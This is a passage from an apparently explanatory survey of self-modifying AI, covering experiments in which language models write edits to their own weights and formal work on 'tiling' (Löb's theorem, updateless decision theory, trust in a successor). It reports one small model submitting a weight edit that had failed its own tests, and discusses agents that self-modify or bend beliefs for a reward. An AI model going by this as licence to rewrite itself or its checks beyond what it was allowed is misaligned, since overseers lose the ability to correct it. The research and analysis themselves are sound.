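| Passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | **47.0** | **43.8** |

In the second experiment, a small model chose training settings for abstract visual puzzles. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before SEAL training. The test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues picked because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings.

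SEAL scores self-edits by their causal effect on later performance. The loop intervenes on the weights of a copy of the model, and the reward depends on how that copy then performs. Scoring beliefs causally led Emily astray, but here the correct answers don't depend on what the model believes, so a better score on a question means a more accurate answer. A milder version of Emily's trade can still occur, because the reward covers only questions about the current passage and doesn't fall when a self-edit damages what the model knew about other passages. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, performance on earlier passages gradually declined. They suggest penalizing such losses in the reward.

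They also suggest that a model could write its own test questions for texts that have none. That would make the method usable on more texts, but it would bring the model closer to the hedonistic agent, because the model would help set the standard for judging its own changes.

In SEAL, people wrote the instruction that tells the model what kind of self-edit to produce, and the training step is fixed. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let the model write that instruction too. This did not make the model learn better. Accuracy on SQuAD peaked at 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best instruction written by people. The model's instructions also quickly became similar to one another, and showing it a record of its best and worst attempts could speed this up.

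Two projects from November 2026 removed the training step, so the model itself determines how its weights change. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter model examines its own right and wrong answers to mathematics problems and writes a program that alters its weights. Eight sessions each produce one candidate model. If any candidate beats the current model's score on 500 hidden problems, the highest-scoring one becomes the new model and writes the next round of edits.

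Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 73.95% to 76.45% on the hidden problems and from 76.30% to 77.75% on a separate test set. The test-set gain is more reliable because the hidden problems were also used to select the winning changes. Gains on the hidden problems in successive rounds were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points, so there is little sign that the model got better at editing itself. But this is self-modification in a fuller sense than SEAL's, because each accepted change alters the system that chooses the next one.

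Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, report a larger gain from a single edit, which raised their 27-billion-parameter model's score from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. Part of the improvement came from finishing more answers. The original model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space, once writing the same sentence 549 times. The edit therefore seems to have changed how the model reasons at least as much as what it believes. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another.

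Both projects measure the causal effect of an edit more carefully than a before-and-after comparison could. The edited and unedited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds, so the difference between them is mostly due to the edit. Zhang and Li then select edits by an automatic rule, while Fan and colleagues let the model decide whether to submit its edit. In five of the first eight sessions that included a check on reserved problems, the model chose to withdraw. Smaller models from the same family made poor decisions. One with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that had failed its own tests, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

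## When an agent would keep its own way of forming beliefs: tiling results

An agent that can rewrite its inference rules also makes a choice when it leaves a rule in place. If the engineer could change how she responds to her gauge and doesn't, she is relying on her present responses to serve her at least as well as any replacement. She can't confirm this by working through every inference she will ever make, because then she would have nothing left to infer. So she needs a more general reason to expect her later inferences to be good.

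In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust as not wanting to interfere. An agent trusts its later self if, given a particular list of possible modifications to that self, it would not prefer to make any of them. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

### Löb's theorem and agents that act on proofs

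Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the tiling problem in 2013 for agents that reason by proof. Their agent takes an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that works the same way and also uses T. Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), explains that they wanted proofs because a proof from true axioms doesn't add a separate risk of disaster with each self-modification. If each one carried a separate 1% risk, an agent would have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them.

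The agent knows that its successor will act only on proofs in T. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent must also know that whatever T proves safe is safe. But Löb's theorem says that if T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ.

1. Suppose T proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true".
2. Construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then φ is true". Formal systems that can do arithmetic can express such sentences.
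3. T can now reason as follows. Suppose L is provable. T can check proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable. Together with L itself, this yields φ, so φ is provable.
4. By step 1, φ is then true. So if L is provable, φ is true.
5. That is what L says, so T has proved L.
6. T can check this proof too, so it knows that L is provable. By step 4, φ is true.

The argument applies to any φ. Suppose φ is "this dangerous action is safe". An agent that accepts in advance that φ is true if provable can prove φ at once, and will take the action. An agent that accepted this for every φ could prove that 1 = 2. A consistent agent can therefore use each proof after finding it, but cannot endorse all of its future proofs in advance, let alone those of a successor.

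An agent could give its successor a weaker formal system, which it can prove sound, but each generation would then be weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to build successors of equal strength, though with odd side effects. One construction produces agents that believe standard set theory is inconsistent. The announcement said that the puzzles were only partly solved and the right criterion for agents that reason with probabilities was still open.

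Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes an easier case, in which the second agent may think but not act. The second agent then serves as a theorem-proving assistant, and the first no longer has to approve in advance everything it might do. For a self-modifying agent, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. This restriction resembles the wall around belief formation that Demski had doubts about, and it similarly takes away some of the agent's freedom to redesign itself.

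### Why probabilistic reasoners escape

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the probabilistic version, "my credence in φ is at least 0.9" replaces "φ is provable". Step 3 requires that whenever the agent's credence in L is at least 0.9, the agent is sure that it is. But a reasoner that can describe its own credences without contradiction knows them only approximately. If its credence is exactly 0.9, it can be sure that the credence is above 0.899, or above 0.8999, but not that it is at least 0.9, so step 3 fails and the proof does not go through.

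A counterexample shows that no other proof could succeed. Let F be a contradiction. The agent is practically certain that F is false, and it knows that its credences in F and not-F add to 1, so it is sure that its credence in F is below 0.9. It accepts "if my credence in F is at least 0.9, then F is true" because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held for credences, the agent would also have to accept F, but it does not. A consistent proof system can't be in this position, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that it never proves a contradiction.

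The forum post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes as a drawback that some results about cooperation between proof-based agents depend on Löb's theorem and so don't carry over directly. Demski still came to prefer the probabilistic approach. In the comments on his *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a call for research partners, he explains that the probabilistic solutions look much less suspicious than the logical ones.

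Removing the obstacle does not by itself give an agent a reason to trust its later beliefs, but logical inductors, which assign probabilities to unsettled mathematical statements, do have one. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that their present expectations come to match what they expect to expect later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that this is not yet trust. A reasoner with credence 0.5 in φ might think itself equally likely to end up at 0.9 or at 0.1, and also think that φ is false whenever it ends up at 0.9. Its later credences average to its present one, but it expects them to be misleading. Both papers therefore prove a stronger property. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that its later credence in φ will be above some number, its present credence in φ on that supposition is at least about that number. This is an approximate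 version of Skyrms's condition M for an agent that learns by thinking.

An agent could have this property and still want to change how it makes decisions, so tiling requires a further argument.

### An agent that does not need to bind itself

The agent in *Understanding Trust* follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. It responds to each observation as it would have wanted to commit to responding, given the credences it had before observing anything. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, however, agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory (CDT or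 EDT) keep the $10. Before the toss, they would therefore want to rewrite themselves to pay, whereas a UDT agent has no need to because it already pays after heads.

Let π\*(o) stand for the agent's response to observation o. In the first version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each response separately:

π\*(o) = the act a with the highest E(u | π\*(o) = a).

The expectation uses the agent's original credences, or prior. A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it tiles if payoffs depend only on how agents behave, because any self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modifying. But they find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one enormous calculation never has to trust a decision it hasn't yet made. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean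 principle requires that an agent be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict.

UDT 1.0 comes closer to meeting that requirement. The main theorem says that under five assumptions,

E(u | self-modify) ≤ max E(u | a),

where the maximum covers every act that is not a self-modification. The agent may be indifferent to rewriting itself, but never strictly prefers it.

### The engineer considers a biased rule

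The theorem is about acts, but adopting a credence can be an act. Suppose the engineer's utility is the negative of her quadratic loss. She again starts at 0.5 and conditions on her gauge, which takes her to 0.9 after a good reading and 0.1 after a bad one. Before she takes a reading, someone offers her a device that would install a biased rule. This rule also takes her to 0.9 after a good reading, but leaves her at 0.5 after a bad one.

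Her present rule has an expected loss of 0.09, as before. The biased rule has an expected loss of 0.25 after a bad reading, which makes its average 0.17. UDT 1.0 gives the same answer as conditioning here, because her response to a bad reading doesn't affect what happens after a good one. From these figures, she can see that the bias would be a mistake. The theorem is meant for an engineer who has to decide whether to leave her rule alone before she has worked out what it will prescribe after a bad reading.

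The proof starts with the value of installing the bias and replaces it, step by step, with something at least as good.

- By *Fine-Grained Fairness*, installing the bias is worth exactly as much as pretending to install it and then responding to a bad reading with 0.5 anyway. *Limited Self-Modification* ensures that there is only one such forced response to consider.
- That combination cannot beat the best combination of a morning act (other than self-modification) and a later response.
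- By *Faith in Joint Argmax*, she expects to do at least that well if she supposes only that she will give "whichever later response belongs to the best combination", without knowing which one it is.
- By *Action Coordination*, this response is also the one that looks best when she considers the bad reading alone.
- By *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*, she is certain that she will give the response that looks best in this way. Supposing it therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the value of leaving her rule in place.

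### Taking the assumptions away

Suppose a client gives the engineer a reward worth 0.1 units of utility for actually using the device, and can tell if she is pretending. Her net loss is then 0.07 if she installs the bias, less than the 0.09 she expects if she keeps her rule, so she installs it. The reward violates Fine-Grained Fairness because it depends on how her mind works and not on what she does. Everitt and colleagues make a similar fairness assumption about beliefs and utilities, which they consider reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. They note that a designer could discourage dangerous changes with a utility function that penalizes all self-modification, but their results make this unnecessary. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) adopts the same assumption for agents whose power to modify themselves is unlimited.

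The client might instead pay 0.2 for *holding* a credence of 0.5 after a bad reading, however she came to hold it. This is fair in the theorem's sense if credences count as acts. The biased rule again has a net loss of 0.07, but now she doesn't need the device, because after a bad reading her existing procedure chooses a credence of 0.5, with a net loss of 0.05, over 0.1, with a loss of 0.09. The theorem holds, yet she ends up with a credence her evidence does not support. Similarly, an updateless Emily who cared only about accuracy would take her bribe without wanting to change herself. Tiling preserves the procedure that chooses an agent's beliefs, even if that procedure chooses them for a reward rather than on the evidence.

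Faith in Joint Argmax fails if the engineer has too little confidence in a calculation she hasn't done. Suppose she is certain she will give whichever response her calculation favours, but thinks that after a bad reading it is equally likely to favour 0.9 or 0.1. A credence of 0.9 after a bad reading has an expected loss of 0.73. She estimates that keeping her rule has an expected loss of 0.25, so she prefers the bias, which has an expected loss of 0.17. A logically omniscient agent could not make this mistake, because it would already know that the calculation favours 0.1.

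Knowledge of Decision Procedure fails if she doubts that she will follow the calculation. For example, she might fear that a bad reading will make her panic and adopt 0.9 out of wishful thinking. If she thinks the probability of this is above 1/4, she does better to fix her response at 0.5 beforehand.

Demski and colleagues illustrate a coordination failure with a two-button game. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and presses again. It knows which press it is making. Two green presses pay $10, two red presses pay $5, and anything else pays nothing. If the agent is 90% sure that its other press is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green only $1, so it presses red. It would rather press green the first time and modify itself to press green the second time, since that would earn $10. Action Coordination rules out such failures between pairs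 of observations.

Limited Self-Modification is needed because of larger traps. It says that a modification changes exactly one response, and that the new response is not itself a self-modification. Suppose three later presses count, with $10 for three greens and $5 for three reds, and the agent is almost certain that each will be red. Changing one or two to green would lose money, so no pair of presses reveals a problem. But a device that changed all three would double the payoff. Demski and colleagues think this assumption could be much weaker, though they expect that agents that learn will still need some limit. An agent can't learn whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

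### Inferences the agent has not made

The five assumptions don't explicitly include logical omniscience, but Faith in Joint Argmax assumes much of it. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing the move, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to have coherent expectations about its own expectations. Earlier researchers, including Paul Christiano, had shown how a probability distribution could describe itself without contradiction, but not in a way a real computer could carry out.

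This is a serious gap for an agent that must choose its inferences because it can't make them all. In the theorem, the agent receives an observation and immediately has the best response. The theorem doesn't represent the choice to calculate one quantity before another, or to stop calculating, and it treats computation as using no resources. The beliefs of an agent that must choose its inferences also change while it thinks, even without new observations. Demski and colleagues therefore suggest that its policy should map complete belief states to acts. But a sentence that lists all of an agent's credences is far longer than any sentence the agent has a credence in, so they also need a way to extend its credences to such sentences.

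Updatelessness creates another difficulty because a logical inductor's earliest credences can be almost anything. An agent that judged every later response by those credences would be stuck with opinions it formed before doing any thinking. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that helps. They illustrate this with a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over every set of tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that some extra coherence conditions would extend this behaviour to computation.

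Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a second paper, "Communication & Trust", as an incremental improvement. The second paper gives every act some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, rather than singling out a class of self-modifying acts that always work. This is more realistic for an agent whose ordinary thinking may also change how it thinks. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research training programme MATS, Demski's current project returns to agents that do update. It models human knowledge and AI as two logical inductors to work out when one should trust the other.

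*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses omniscience by first supposing that the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε. The later steps of the proof are equalities, so the error doesn't grow, and no self-modification looks better than the alternatives by more than ε. The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same choices and tests hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and predicts its reward. If the agent's estimates track the rewards it receives, its average error tends to zero, and so does the average amount by which self-modification looks better than the alternatives.

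An average can tend to zero while the agent still makes occasional mistakes, and one mistake may be enough to modify the agent permanently. The argument also requires conditions on the choices, including that the truly best act is not a self-modification. That condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the argument mainly shows that a learning agent will come to recognize that the condition holds.

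Another condition is that the agent's choice in one situation is not evidence about its choice in another. In the paper's example of a violation, one act is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's later response, and a second act is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better by 0.1 whichever response follows. But if taking the first act is a sure sign of the worse response and taking the second is a sure sign of the better one, their expected values are 0.2 and 0.8. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the agent's later choice in place of the predictor's.

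The paper offers two ways to do without this independence. An agent can aim for a limited kind of optimality that it can check from its own point of view. Or, if it must find the best policy overall, it can commit to exploring. The second option would help an agent like the patient who gave up on the placebo after one failure. But it works only if the agent keeps exploring even when its current beliefs imply that exploration is a waste, which is when Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would choose to stop.
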